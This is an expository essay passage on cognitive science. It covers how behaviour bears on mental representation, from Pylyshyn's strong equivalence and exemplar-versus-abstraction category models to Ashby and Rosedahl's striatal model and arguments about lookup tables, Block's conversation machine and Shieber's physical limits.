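Pylyshyn also accepted that theories should pair a representation with a process, but he wanted an explanation to do more than predict behaviour. In *What has language to do with perception?*, he notes that a multiple regression equation, a statistical formula fitted to data, can do that too. He adds that a programmer can turn any "crackpot theory" into a working program by labelling one part an "image" and another the "mind's eye". He thought an explanation must separate the mind's fixed mechanisms from what a person knows and from the methods she adopts for a particular task, with independent evidence for each.

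*What Is Cognitive Psychology?* defines two systems as weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. A calculator and a schoolchild may give the same answer to every sum without being strongly equivalent.

Anderson's two models may pass this test. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, counts two procedures as strongly equivalent if their intermediate states match one to one and, whenever one procedure passes from one state to the next, the other passes between the matching states. Anderson's f provides this match, so turning the grid and changing the angle values are strongly equivalent by Buller's definition, provided that we count the same steps in each. They differ only if we also require the same basic operations, and then we need a way to find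 out which operations are basic in a person.

Pylyshyn suggested response times as one source of evidence, and they can distinguish procedures that give the same answers. Saul Sternberg showed people lists of one to six digits and then asked whether a test digit had been on the list. If people searched the list in order and stopped at a match, they would need 3.5 comparisons on average to find a digit in a list of six, but six to establish that a digit was absent. The time to answer "yes" should therefore rise about half as steeply with the length of the list as the time to answer "no". Sternberg found that both rose equally steeply, which suggested that people search the whole list even after finding the digit.

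This result is evidence against one kind of search, but it does not show the format of the digits. A model also does not predict times by itself, because we cannot convert a number of steps into a duration without knowing how long each step takes. Buller argues that researchers can use response times to decide between such models only if each type of computational step corresponds to a type of brain process. Researchers who use times to discover how the mind works are therefore already assuming something about the brain. The problem can be more basic in categorization, where many models have no parameters for time, according to *place of time in cognition* (2020).

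Sternberg's result also shows why efficiency is a poor guide. Buller cites it as evidence that the brain is inefficient, since a search that stopped at the match would need fewer comparisons. But Sternberg proposed a model in which the full search is more efficient, which can be true if comparing digits is fast and pausing to check the result is slow.

### When beliefs change the result

Pylyshyn's other test is whether a change in what people believe changes the pattern in their behaviour. He illustrates it in *What is Cognitive Science?* with a box that sends out electrical pulses. A double pulse normally comes before a single one, but the order is reversed after a certain longer signal. The box is sending English words in Morse code, in which a single pulse stands for E, a double pulse for I and the longer signal for C, so the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". Someone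 who didn't know this might build a model of the box with the rule in its circuits, but the pattern would disappear if the box sent German words instead.

He applies the same reasoning to one of Kosslyn's experiments. People memorised a map, imagined it, and focused on one landmark. When the experimenter named another landmark, they took longer to "see" it the further it was from the first on the map. Many researchers concluded that mental images have spatial extent. But Pylyshyn's group asked people to imagine lights on the map, with one going off as another came on, and to press a button when they could see the newly lit place. Their response times no longer depended on distance.

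So people do not have to scan across the distance between two places in an image. In Kosslyn's task, they may have used tacit knowledge, which guides behaviour though the person cannot state it. They know that looking across a real map takes time, and they may have acted this out. The result undermines the claim that a fixed spatial medium forces people to scan. But an imagery theorist could answer that people discard one picture and form another, which again changes the assumed process and keeps the assumed format.

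This kind of evidence also doesn't show which of Anderson's two models is right. Pylyshyn reports that the speed of mental rotation varies with the figure, the comparison object and the task, so he denies that rotation is a basic operation of the mind. If he is right, a model that turns every grid at one fixed rate and a model that changes every angle value at that rate are both wrong.

More than two decades later, Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, still defended the provisional view that thinking in images uses the same form of representation as other thinking and differs only in what it is about. He added that he did not really believe this, but he complained that nobody had yet said clearly how images are different.

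### Exemplars and summaries

The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou extended the problem to categories in a 1990 chapter called *On the Indistinguishability of Exemplar Memory and Abstraction in Category Representation*. He argued that we cannot tell from people's behaviour whether they store exemplars or abstractions, because theorists can give either kind of memory the information and processes it needs to produce the same behaviour as the other.

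In the earlier example, category A contains 111, 110 and 011, and category B contains 000, 001 and 100. Suppose a learner keeps no records of items, only eight counts for each category: the number of items she has seen, the number with a 1 on each feature, and the number with 1s on each combination of features. To classify 101, she multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results.

| What she counts | A | B | Weight for 101 |
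|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 3 | 3 | 0.04 |
| 1 on the first feature | 2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 1 on the second | 3 | 0 | −0.032 |
| 1 on the third | 2 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 1 on the first and second | 2 | 0 | −0.128 |
| 1 on the first and third | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 on the second and third | 2 | 0 | −0.128 |
| 1 on all three | 1 | 0 | −0.512 |

The totals are 0.28 for A and 0.44 for B, the same as the exemplar model's summed similarities when every mismatch value is 0.2. She will therefore answer A 39 per cent of the time, just as a learner who consulted six records would. The weights come from multiplying out the exemplar model's similarity formula, and the same method gives the weights for any other test item.

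This works because the counts preserve everything about the studied items except their order. For example, two A items had 1s on the first and second features, and one A item had 1s on all three, so exactly one must have been 110. Category averages would not be enough to work this out. Whether an abstraction can always mimic exemplars therefore depends on how much information it contains, and a "prototype" usually contains much less than these eight counts.

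The learner never reconstructs an item from her counts in order to answer, just as the person with the propositional R doesn't have to draw a grid. This is a reason not to treat the counts as stored exemplars, even though the count of items with three 1s is also a count of how often she saw 111.

Which structure is more efficient depends on the number of features and studied items. With 25 two-valued features, she would need more than 33 million counts for each category, so a modest number of records seems far more plausible. With three features and a thousand studied items, eight counts take much less storage than a thousand records.

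Forgetting might separate the two learners better. If the learner who stores records loses the one for 011, he can still use the others. To match that loss, four of the other learner's counts would have to change at once. If only one count changed, so that her memory for A showed no items with 1s on both the first and third features, her total for 101 would fall to −0.36, which no set of records could produce. A theorist could preserve the mimicry by assuming that the right counts change together, but that assumption would need its own evidence. Ashby and Rosedahl's model of changing connections between brain cells is a less artificial example of such mimicry.

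Researchers on word meaning faced a similar problem in 1975. James Hollan argued that the contrast between feature models and network models was illusory, because anyone can rewrite a list of features as a network. The word "bird" becomes a node linked to a node for each feature, such as wings or flying. Lance Rips, Edward Smith and Edward Shoben, whose feature-comparison model Hollan had criticised, replied that the choice still matters because the two formats lead researchers to different assumptions about processing.

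Both sides had a point. A program can carry out the feature model's comparison on a network by counting the nodes that both words link to, but the network theories of the time relied on following paths between nodes. Experiments on response times could test these two processes, but results that favoured one would not show whether memory contains lists or links.

### A category node

*Neural Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compares two small networks, only one of which contains a category. Both have the task of predicting an object's hidden features from its visible ones. Most of the objects are either "bleggs" or "rubes". Bleggs are blue, egg-shaped and furred, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are red, cube-shaped and smooth, do not glow and contain palladium.

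The first network has a node for each of the five features and a connection between every pair, ten in all. The second adds a central node for "blegg or rube" and connects each feature only to that node, which takes five connections. With a hundred features, the first network would need 4,950 connections and the second would need 100.

For ordinary objects, the two networks make much the same predictions. If an object is furred, egg-shaped and reddish purple, activity passes back and forth between the feature nodes of the first network until it settles on "glows" and "contains vanadium". No node stands for being a blegg, but an observer could easily say the network had recognised one. In the second network, the visible features activate the central node, which then activates the hidden features. That takes a single pass, whereas the first network may settle slowly or keep oscillating.

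The two networks make different predictions if red objects never glow but red, furred objects usually have the other features of a blegg. The first network can learn a strong negative connection between red and glowing and still predict vanadium from fur. The second has to send all its evidence through the central node. If that node favours "blegg", the network predicts both vanadium and a glow, and if it favours "rube", it predicts neither. An experimenter could therefore tell the networks apart by testing their predictions for a furred red egg that contains vanadium and does not glow, even if they made the same predictions for a thousand typical bleggs.

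Anderson's theorem does not apply here, because the central node discards distinctions that the first network keeps. But the test distinguishes only between these two networks, since an engineer could add a node for furred red objects to the second network, which would then predict the missing glow. Neither network can easily handle a case in which blue and a round shape each indicate vanadium on their own but palladium together, unless someone adds nodes.

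Yudkowsky guessed that the brain is closer to the second design because it is faster and needs fewer connections. A commenter on the essay thought the cortex was more like a sparse version of the first, and another replied that both kinds of connection exist. For example, someone who sees a sliver of a drink can's label may recognise the brand and use it to guess the rest of the label. The same person may also know, without consulting any category, that battered cars are seldom hot-pink Mercedes.

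## An exemplar model in which no exemplars are retrieved

Ashby and Rosedahl offer a more realistic mimic than the learner who kept eight counts. They based their model on the brain's wiring and proved, under five assumptions, that it matches the generalized context model exactly. In their model, a learner who sees an item feels an urge to answer A or B without retrieving any records.

They gave up separate records for an anatomical reason. The striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps connect perception with action, receives signals from nearly all of the cortex. Between 50,000 and 350,000 cortical cells converge on each striatal cell, while a cortical cell may reach as few as 10 to 100 striatal cells. The striatum therefore seems to have too few cells for every example a person meets to have its own. Earlier process models of exemplar theory, such as John Kruschke's 1992 network ALCOVE,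 add a node for each new stimulus, but their model adds none.

### How a link comes to hold a sum

The model has a large array of sensory units in the cortex and two groups of striatal cells, one for each answer. Each sensory unit responds most to one preferred stimulus, and less to other stimuli the more they differ from it. When stimulus i appears, the unit that prefers stimulus k responds with strength

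s(i, k) = e^(−c · d(i, k))

This is the similarity formula of the generalized context model, but here it describes how strongly a cell fires rather than how much a test item resembles a stored record.

In the running example, category A contains 111, 110 and 011, category B contains 000, 001 and 100, and every mismatch value is 0.2. The array needs eight units, one for each possible item, including 101 and 010, which the learner never sees in training. Each unit has one link to the A group and one to the B group, and all sixteen links start close to zero.

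Suppose she sees 111, answers A and learns that she was right. The reward releases dopamine, a chemical that strengthens links that have just been active. Each unit's link to the A group grows in proportion to how strongly the unit responded. The unit for 101 responded with strength 0.2, because 101 differs from 111 on one feature. When she later labels 110 and 011 correctly, the same unit responds with strength 0.04 each time. Its link to the A group has now grown by

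0.2 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.28

where 1 is the growth that a full-strength response produces. Correct answers to 000, 001 and 100 strengthen its link to the B group by 0.04 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.44. These are the totals that the exemplar model reaches for 101 by consulting six records.

More generally, if she has correctly labelled each A item j a total of n(j) times, the link from unit k to the A group has strength

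w(A, k) = g · Σ n(j) · s(j, k)

where the sum runs over the A items and g is the growth from one full-strength response.

When she sees 101 in the test, the unit for 101 responds most. In this simplified model only the most active link counts, so the A group receives w(A, 101). It fires at a rate equal to the natural logarithm of that input. On the way to the motor areas, the signal picks up a bias for the answer A and some random noise:

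Y(A) = ln w(A, k) + ln b(A) + noise

The B group does the same, and she gives the answer with the stronger signal. If the noise follows a double exponential distribution, a lopsided curve with one long tail, the chance that A wins has a simple form. It is e raised to A's noiseless signal, divided by the sum of that quantity for A and for B. Raising e to a logarithm undoes the logarithm, so

P(A) = b(A)·w(A, k) / [b(A)·w(A, k) + b(B)·w(B, k)]

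The factor g cancels, leaving the generalized context model's choice rule, with n(j) as the strength of each stored example. For 101 the result is 0.28/0.72, or 39 per cent.

### Five assumptions

The proof depends on these assumptions:

1. Errors do not change any links.
2. Only links to the group whose answer won can change.
3. All links start out negligibly weak.
4. The growth factor g stays the same throughout training.
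5. The noise follows a double exponential distribution.

Ashby and Rosedahl consider the first, second and fourth assumptions biologically unreasonable and the fifth arbitrary. Real striatal links weaken when an expected reward fails to arrive, so errors should matter. The first two assumptions partly offset each other, though, because without them links to the wrong group would strengthen after correct answers and weaken after errors, and these changes might roughly cancel. The fourth assumption also depends on two effects cancelling. As the learner improves, her striatal cells respond more strongly, which should make links grow faster, but she also comes to expect the reward, so her brain releases less dopamine. The factor g stays constant only if these two effects balance exactly.

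The third assumption is easier to defend, because the initial strengths matter less as training goes on. The logarithm is also odd, though it is not on the list, because it can be negative and has no upper limit, whereas a cell's firing rate cannot be negative or infinite.

To see how much depended on these assumptions, they ran simulations that kept only the third. Links to both groups now changed after every trial, dopamine depended on the gap between expected and actual reward, and the noise was normally distributed. The simulations used the design of a 1986 experiment by Nosofsky, which split 16 stimuli into categories in four ways, with 1,200 training trials and 3,500 test trials for each. The table gives r², the share of the variation in one set of predictions that another accounts for.

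| Condition | Exact version and relaxed version | Relaxed version and refitted generalized context model |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensional | .999 | .999 |
| Criss-cross | .998 | .999 |
| Interior-exterior | .981 | .981 |
| Diagonal | .955 | .990 |

In the diagonal condition, changing the free parameters of the generalized context model recovers most of the lost agreement. A psychologist who fitted that model to the choices of someone whose brain worked this way would get an excellent fit, and might well conclude that she had stored exemplars. The match doesn't depend on the implausible details, though the figures compare models with each other after long training and so don't show that people learn this way. Ashby and Rosedahl conclude that comparing the two models by how well they fit categorization data is probably fruitless.

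### A table of response strengths

After the learner has labelled each of the six training items correctly once, her links have these strengths, in units of g:

| Unit for item | Link to A | Link to B | Chance of answering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1.4 | 0.088 | 94% |
| 110 | 1.24 | 0.248 | 83% |
| 011 | 1.24 | 0.248 | 83% |
| 010 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 61% |
| 101 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 39% |
| 001 | 0.248 | 1.24 | 17% |
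| 100 | 0.248 | 1.24 | 17% |
| 000 | 0.088 | 1.4 | 6% |

She holds a table with two response strengths for every item she might meet. She needs only one row to answer, and two of the rows are for items she has never seen. No row is a record of a single item, because all three A items contributed to every number in the A column.

Even so, someone who could read the whole table could work out which items she had trained on. The eight strengths in the A column are sums of known similarities, so they give eight equations for eight unknown counts. Solving them means inverting the table of similarities between items. Here the recipe for any item is short:

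1. Take the strength of its own unit.
2. Subtract 0.2 times the strengths of the three units one feature away.
3. Add 0.04 times the strengths of the three units two features away.
4. Subtract 0.008 times the strength of the unit three features away.
5. Divide by 0.96³, which is about 0.8847.

For 110, the first four steps give 1.24 − 0.4176 + 0.0643 − 0.0020 = 0.8847, and the division gives 1. For 101, the same four steps give 0.28 − 0.3792 + 0.1027 − 0.0035 = 0. So she has correctly labelled 110 as an A once and has never correctly labelled 101 as an A.

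She therefore still has information about the exemplars, although she retrieves none of them. The generalized context model correctly describes the information she has, but not its format. The table and a set of records preserve the same distinctions, as Anderson's theorem requires, apart from the order of the trials and any errors she made.

Recovering the items also requires measuring the strengths accurately. If the items were much more alike, with mismatch values of 0.9, a small error in the strengths could grow up to a thousandfold in the recovered counts. In a real brain, where cells are noisy, the information might be present but impossible to extract.

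The equivalence also holds only while the learner's attention stays fixed. Suppose after training she starts to attend almost entirely to the second feature, so its mismatch value falls to 0.01 and the others rise to about 0.89. If she had stored records, she could compare 101 with them using the new values, and her chance of answering A would fall from 39 per cent to about 1 per cent. But her links already contain the old similarities. The unit for 101 still responds most, so her chance of answering A stays at 39 per cent until further training changes the links.

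### Two other readings of the equation

The proof builds on *Categorization as probability density estimation* (Ashby and Alfonso-Reese, 1995), which showed that most popular exemplar models are equivalent to a statistical method for estimating how common different values are. The method places a small hump over each observation and adds up the humps, so the total is high where observations cluster. The similarity function in an exemplar model is one of these humps, as is the response curve of a sensory cell in the neural model.

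The A column of the table adds up to 5.184. Dividing each entry by this total gives an estimate of how often a member of A looks like each item. For 101, the estimate is 0.28/5.184, or 5.4 per cent, and the same calculation for B gives 8.5 per cent. If A and B are equally common, an item that looks like 101 therefore has a 39 per cent probability of being an A. A prototype model makes the stronger assumption that the members of each category follow a curve of a known shape, so the learner has to estimate only a few numbers, such as the curve's centre.

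*Exemplar models as a mechanism for performing Bayesian inference* (Shi, Griffiths, Feldman and colleagues, 2010) offers the second reading. In Bayesian inference, a person starts with a probability for each hypothesis, called the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Doing this for every hypothesis can take a great deal of calculation, so statisticians often draw a limited number of cases from a convenient distribution and give each one a weight, a shortcut called importance sampling. If they draw the cases from the prior, the weights are the likelihoods.

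Shi and colleagues showed that an exemplar model does the same calculation if the stored examples are samples from the prior and similarity is proportional to likelihood. Suppose our learner thinks there is a one in six chance that she misperceived each feature. A true 111 would then look like 101 with a probability of 5/6 × 1/6 × 5/6, and a true 110 would be one fifth as likely to look like 101. The similarities 0.2 and 0.04 are in the same ratio. If she weights her six examples this way and adds up the weights for A, she again gets 39 per cent. In simulations of tasks such as speech perception and predicting everyday events, a few exemplars were often enough to account for people's performance.

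Neither reading shows what she stores. Shi and colleagues propose stored examples as the mechanism, but links that already contain the weighted sums would give the same answer. The statistical reading describes the estimate she makes but not how she makes it.

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a model can describe a system: what it computes, the steps by which it does so, and the physical parts that carry out the steps. Ashby and Rosedahl place the original exemplar equations at the first level. The equations give the proportion of A answers over many repetitions of a trial but do not describe the steps on any one trial. On this view, theorists arrived at the equations through the idea of retrieving examples, but the equations do not include retrieval.

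### Delayed feedback

Researchers have tried to tell the accounts apart by looking for effects that depend on how learning happens. Many of their experiments compare two kinds of task. In a rule-based task, the learner can put the correct rule into words, such as "thick stripes are A". In an information-integration task, the learner has to combine features, such as the width and tilt of stripes, in a way that is hard to describe. The neural model is a simplified part of a larger theory called COVIS, in which a separate verbal system handles rules, so the model's predictions concern information-integration tasks.

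One prediction is that people should learn little from feedback that arrives too late, because dopamine can strengthen a link only while a trace of the link's recent activity remains. In studies by Todd Maddox and colleagues, delays of 2.5 seconds or more eliminated almost all information-integration learning, while delays of up to 10 seconds did not affect rule-based learning. In *Feedback and Stimulus-Offset Timing Effects in Perceptual Category Learning*, Worthy, Markman and Maddox (2013) found that information-integration learning was better when feedback came after half a second than when it came immediately or after a full second, as they had predicted from a model of the striatum. Exemplar theory does not obviously explain why a short delay should help.

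But timing may not explain the harm from longer delays. Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012), in *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, taught students to sort striped patches into four categories, with feedback after half a second or five seconds. When another, randomly chosen striped patch filled the wait, the longer delay impaired information-integration learning but had little effect on rule-based learning, as in the earlier studies. When the same cross-hatched pattern filled every wait, the study detected no selective effect of delay. The difference between the two experiments was statistically significant, although dopamine should arrive equally late in both.

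Dunn and colleagues suggest that the striped patches interfered with the students' memory of the stimulus they had just classified. This explanation fits exemplar theory quite well, because a learner who stores an item with its label has to remember the item until the label arrives. An exemplar theorist would still need to explain why rule-based learning suffered less.

### A stored threshold

*Is There a Criterion in Criterial Learning?* (Crossley, Pelzer and Ashby, 2026) used delays to test whether people store a simpler structure, a threshold. Someone who sorts thick stripes from thin ones may store a threshold and compare each new width with it. Or she may have only links between widths and answers, and the threshold is just the point where her answers change. A stored threshold should drift while she holds it in memory, so a long gap between trials should impair learning. If she has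 only links, the gap should do little harm, but delayed feedback should impair learning.

Participants were told which feature mattered, so they only had to learn the position of the threshold. They learned more slowly when they waited 3.5 seconds for feedback, but not when they waited 3.5 seconds between trials. This favours links, but the evidence is not very strong. The analysis excluded people who learned unusually slowly, which left 42 of 59 participants, and the difference disappears when everyone is included.

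They also simulated eight models with a stored threshold and four with links. Nearly all settings of the link models predicted the observed result, that delayed feedback would do the most harm. The stored-threshold models always predicted it too if a longer delay made each update smaller, but if the delay did not affect how the learner updated her threshold, they always predicted that the long gap between trials would do the most harm. A theorist can therefore keep the stored threshold by changing the process that updates it. Crossley and colleagues doubt that such a threshold could be in working memory, which generally copes well with delayed feedback, but they allow that it might be in the cerebellum.

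### Switched keys and striatal damage

In the neural model, the learned links lead to motor areas, so swapping the response keys after training should disrupt performance. A learner who had stored examples with the labels A and B would only have to remember which key now meant A. *Procedural Learning in Perceptual Categorization* (Ashby, Ell and Waldron, 2003) found that swapping the keys impaired performance on an information-integration task but had little effect on a rule-based one.

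Nosofsky, Stanton and Zaki (2005), in *Procedural interference in perceptual classification*, repeated the finding but attributed it to the complexity of the task. They argued that people had learned the harder categories less well, so any disruption did more harm. Dunn and colleagues reanalysed their data by plotting performance on one task against performance on the other. If both depend on a single underlying quantity, such as how much people have learned, the points should fall on one rising curve. The scores after the switch fell close to the curve from training, and a statistical test could not reject a single quantity. A larger effect on one task is therefore weak evidence for two systems, although this result does not prove that one system handles both tasks. An exemplar theorist could also suppose that people store the key press with each example.

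*Neural Interpretation Exemplar Theory* (2021) lists retina-specific learning as another finding that exemplar theory had not explained. In this kind of learning, what people learn in one part of the visual field does not fully carry over to another. Links from sensory cells with a fixed position in the visual field would explain this, but so might a record that included the item's position.

Damage to the striatum is harder for a purely cognitive theory to address. People with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the supply of dopamine to the striatum, have trouble learning information-integration categories, while many people with amnesia learn categories normally. The neural model predicts the Parkinson's result because in that model the learning happens in the striatum. The cognitive version of exemplar theory isn't tied to any brain region, so the result doesn't contradict it. Damage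 could also impair learning from feedback without destroying a store of examples elsewhere.

### Whether changed links are exemplar memory

An exemplar theorist can accept all of this evidence and reply that the changed links are the exemplar memory. Jones (2018), in *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory*, takes the model as support for exemplar theory, which critics had said had no plausible implementation in the brain. He wrongly describes the model as adding nodes, but his main point doesn't depend on that. Ashby and Rosedahl call their model a neural version of exemplar theory and allow that the strength of a link could count as an "exemplar representation". They add that activating the link would produce an urge to respond, without retrieving any example.

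The reply is reasonable if exemplar memory just means information about particular items that guides later choices. It fits less well with the definition of an exemplar as a record of one item, because each item changes many links and each link combines many items. Two learners with the same training and the same choices, one with separate records and one with links, would also make different errors after damage. Suppose the learner with records loses the one for 110. Her A total for 110 falls from 1.24 to 0.24, so her chance of calling it an A drops from 83 to 49 per cent. Her chance of calling 101 an A falls from 39 to 35 per cent, because the lost record had contributed to that answer too. If the learner with links loses the link from the unit for 110 to the A group, she never calls 110 an A, but her answers to 101 do not change.

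## What a lookup table is, and how behaviour bears on whether there is one

A lookup table is the simplest structure anyone could store to answer questions, and sceptics often suspect one when a person or machine gets the answers right without seeming to understand them. It fails one answer at a time, as the learner with links does.

A lookup table is a finite list of inputs, each paired with an output. To use one, a learner finds the entry whose input exactly matches the one she is given and gives the output stored with it, without working anything out. Suppose a child has memorised the products from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and knows nothing else about multiplication. Her table has 144 entries, and she can only guess at a product that isn't among them. The entries are also independent, so if she has memorised 7 × 8 as 54, she will still get the other 143 products right, including 8 × 7.

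Ashby and Rosedahl's model nearly fits this definition, although the learner still has to compare a row's two strengths. The model also has rows for unseen items, which shows that a table can contain answers nobody taught, provided learning adds them.

A rule, such as long multiplication, is a set of operations that works out the output from the input. A mistake in a rule tends to affect many outputs. A child who forgets to carry will get the wrong answer for every product that requires carrying.

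A cache stores results that another process has already worked out, so the learner doesn't have to repeat the work. It has the format of a lookup table, but a learner who finds no entry in her cache can fall back on the original process and then add the new result. A learner who retrieves the nearest stored case doesn't need an exact match. She gives the output stored with the most similar input, so she always has an answer, though it may be wrong. Exemplar models are similar, but they usually combine many stored cases.

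| What the learner uses | 7 × 8 | 13 × 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Table up to 12 × 12 | 56 | A guess |
| Rule | 56 | 156 |
| Cache up to 12 × 12, with a rule behind it | 56, quickly | 156, slowly the first time |
| Nearest stored case | 56 | 144, the answer to 12 × 12 |

Most real methods combine rules with lookup. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper follows a rule, but the rule requires 100 products of single digits, which she probably remembers. So when we ask whether a person is using a table, we have to say which part of the task we mean.

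### Why a table runs out

The difference between tables and procedures is central to Randy Gallistel and Adam King's 2009 book *Memory and the Computational Brain*. They argued that a table can return only answers that are already stored in it. A compact procedure, meaning one that takes far less space to describe than the table it replaces, can generate answers that were never stored.

For example, a table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10^19 entries. The instructions for long multiplication fit on a page, along with the 100 products of single digits they rely on, and they work for numbers of any length.

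The table grows especially fast when an answer depends on many inputs. One of Gallistel and King's main examples is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then runs more or less straight home. If an outward journey has 100 steps, each in one of eight directions, there are 8^100, or about 2 × 10^90, possible journeys. An ant could not store the way home from each of them, but it could keep two totals, one for how far it has gone north or south and one for how far east or west, and update them at every step.

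Gallistel and King concluded that brains must have a memory they can write to and read from, roughly as a computer does, and that the changing connections neuroscientists describe are not enough. *Challenging neuroscience to explain cognition* (2010), a critical review of their book, argues that much of their case attacks a straw man. It says that most cognitive neuroscientists already believe in representations, and that it isn't clear the mechanisms they study are too weak. This is a reasonable objection to the conclusion about the brain, but it doesn't change how large a lookup table the ant would need.

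*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) explains the failure of tables by how stored items are retrieved, rather than by the size of the table. It compares two learners who have practised on lists of up to 40 symbols. The first stores each symbol under its position and looks up the position she needs. On a longer list she meets the label "position 41", which she hasn't learned to use. The second moves a counter up one step for each symbol she hears. To answer, she recalls the symbol she heard the last time the counter showed its current value, says it, and moves the counter down one step, so she recites the list in reverse order. She meets the same few situations however long the list is. Both learners store every symbol, so the presence of stored items doesn't tell us whether a learner can handle new lengths.

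### Why some table always fits

A researcher only ever has a finite record of a learner's answers, and some lookup table fits any finite record. She can construct one by listing every question the learner met with the answer he gave. If he answered the same question differently on two occasions, she can treat the whole sequence of questions up to that point as the input. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, makes the general point that a lookup table can realise any finite function. The researcher therefore can't infer anything about this particular learner from the fact that some table fits, because one would have fitted whatever he did.

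The hypothesis becomes testable once the researcher says in advance what the table contains. Otherwise every entry is a free parameter. If each of the 144 products could be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, there would be 10^432 possible tables and only one would be entirely correct, so we would have no reason to expect correct answers from a child just because she had some table. If we suppose that she has the table her school taught her, we can expect correct answers and also predict where the table should stop.

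A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an answer supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the answer if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose the first hypothesis is that the child can carry out a general procedure for multiplication, and the second is that she has only the school table. Suppose also that she gets one familiar product in twenty wrong under either hypothesis. If she answers 7 × 8 correctly, the ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so her answer doesn't favour either hypothesis. Correct answers to all 144 products wouldn't either.

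This depends on the assumption about slips. If we assumed a child with a table slips only once in a hundred products, 144 correct answers in a row would favour the table by about 380 to 1. But the answers would then be evidence of reliability, and a very careful child using a procedure could also get all 144 right.

Now the researcher asks for 13 × 12. A child with only the table has to guess. If she guesses sensibly among about fifty numbers above 144, her chance of saying 156 is 0.02. A child with the procedure might have a 0.9 chance of being right, allowing for more slips on a harder problem. A correct answer therefore favours the procedure by 0.9/0.02, or 45 to 1.

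The researcher multiplies her earlier odds by this ratio. If she first thought the table was a hundred times more likely than the procedure, her odds for the procedure rise from 1:100 to 45:100, a probability of 31 per cent. If the child then answers 14 × 13 correctly and the same figures apply, the odds rise to 2,025:100, or 95 per cent. Two correct answers outside the table can therefore reverse her opinion, although 144 correct answers inside it would have had no effect.

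A wrong answer to 13 × 12 has a probability of 0.1 if she uses the procedure and 0.98 if she uses the table, so it favours the table by about ten to one. The particular mistake is also evidence, since an answer of 144 may mean she is retrieving the nearest stored case, 12 × 12.

The calculation depends on what we know about what the child has learned. If there is a 5 per cent chance that she has memorised 13 × 12, the probability of a correct answer from a child with a table rises from 0.02 to about 0.07, and the ratio falls from 45 to 13. A correct answer is also evidence only against her having a table and nothing else. She might have looked up 12 × 12 and added another 12, which would take both a table and some understanding of multiplication. To test for that, the researcher could time the answers or ask for 387 × 46, which would take more than one stored product and one addition.

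### A machine that stores every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a table so large that a machine could hold a conversation by looking up its replies there. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. That view was inspired by the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

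Block points out that people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. He imagines a large team that picks out and records all those in which one party's replies are sensible. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with all three sentences, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Because the input to the table is the whole conversation so far, the machine can seem to remember what the judge said half an hour ago.

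The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it made a clever pun, a member of the team had thought of the pun and put it there. He compares it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. We would take Jones for a genius until we learned his method. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism. He claimed that at least one way of producing sensible replies does not count as intelligent, but he allowed that Martians might process information quite differently from humans and still be intelligent.

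Whatever a judge says within the hour, the machine replies as an intelligent speaker would, so no test of that length could expose it through its replies.

Block also estimated how large the machine would be. He supposed that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's test uses 100 of them. That makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, strings of sentences, compared with about 10^80 particles in the observable universe. His machine needs only the sensible strings, and he describes a smaller version that stores one reply to each thing the judge might say. Only the judge's 50 sentences then create new branches, but this still leaves (10^15)^50, or 10^750, complete conversations.

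In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) makes a more detailed estimate. A judge limited to the 10,000 most common words, a few invented words, a little punctuation and 500 characters per message can still type more than 10^367 different messages. Over 50 exchanges, this gives about 10^18,350 conversations, though McDermott prints 10^17,500.

Block replied that the size does not matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is and thought a merely logically possible machine was enough to refute it. This is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour, but it doesn't help someone who has just had a conversation and wants to know whether the other party was using a table. For that question, it matters whether such a table could actually exist.

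Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, asks how long a test a memorizing machine could pass if it had to obey the laws of physics. He estimates that speech carries about 5 bits of information per word at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits a second. The number of conversations the machine must be ready for therefore doubles 16.7 times every second, growing about a hundred thousandfold. He then generously supposes that the machine fills the universe and stores one bit in every Planck volume, which is about 4 × 10^−105 cubic metres. It would then hold about 5 × 10^183 bits, or roughly 2^610, and would run out of storage after 610/16.7 seconds, or about 37 seconds.

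If the universe were ten times greater in radius, the machine would gain only 0.6 seconds. The machine would also have to fetch each reply before the judge noticed a delay, and when Shieber allows for the time signals take to travel, the limit drops to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius that held a trillion bits per cubic centimetre would hold enough for less than six seconds of conversation.

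We can therefore be as sure as we are of anything in physics that someone who has talked sensibly for several minutes about whatever the judge chose is not using an exhaustive table. Shieber's argument rules out such a table in practice, which is compatible with Block's having shown that sensible replies do not logically guarantee a particular kind of process. Shieber's figures don't apply to machines that store less and work out the rest. Block suggested that a smaller set of conversations combined with some tricks might do as well as an ordinary bored person, but such a machine would no longer be just a table. McDermott thinks that anyone who tried to shrink the table enough would end up doing serious research in artificial intelligence.

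### Is the machine really unintelligent?

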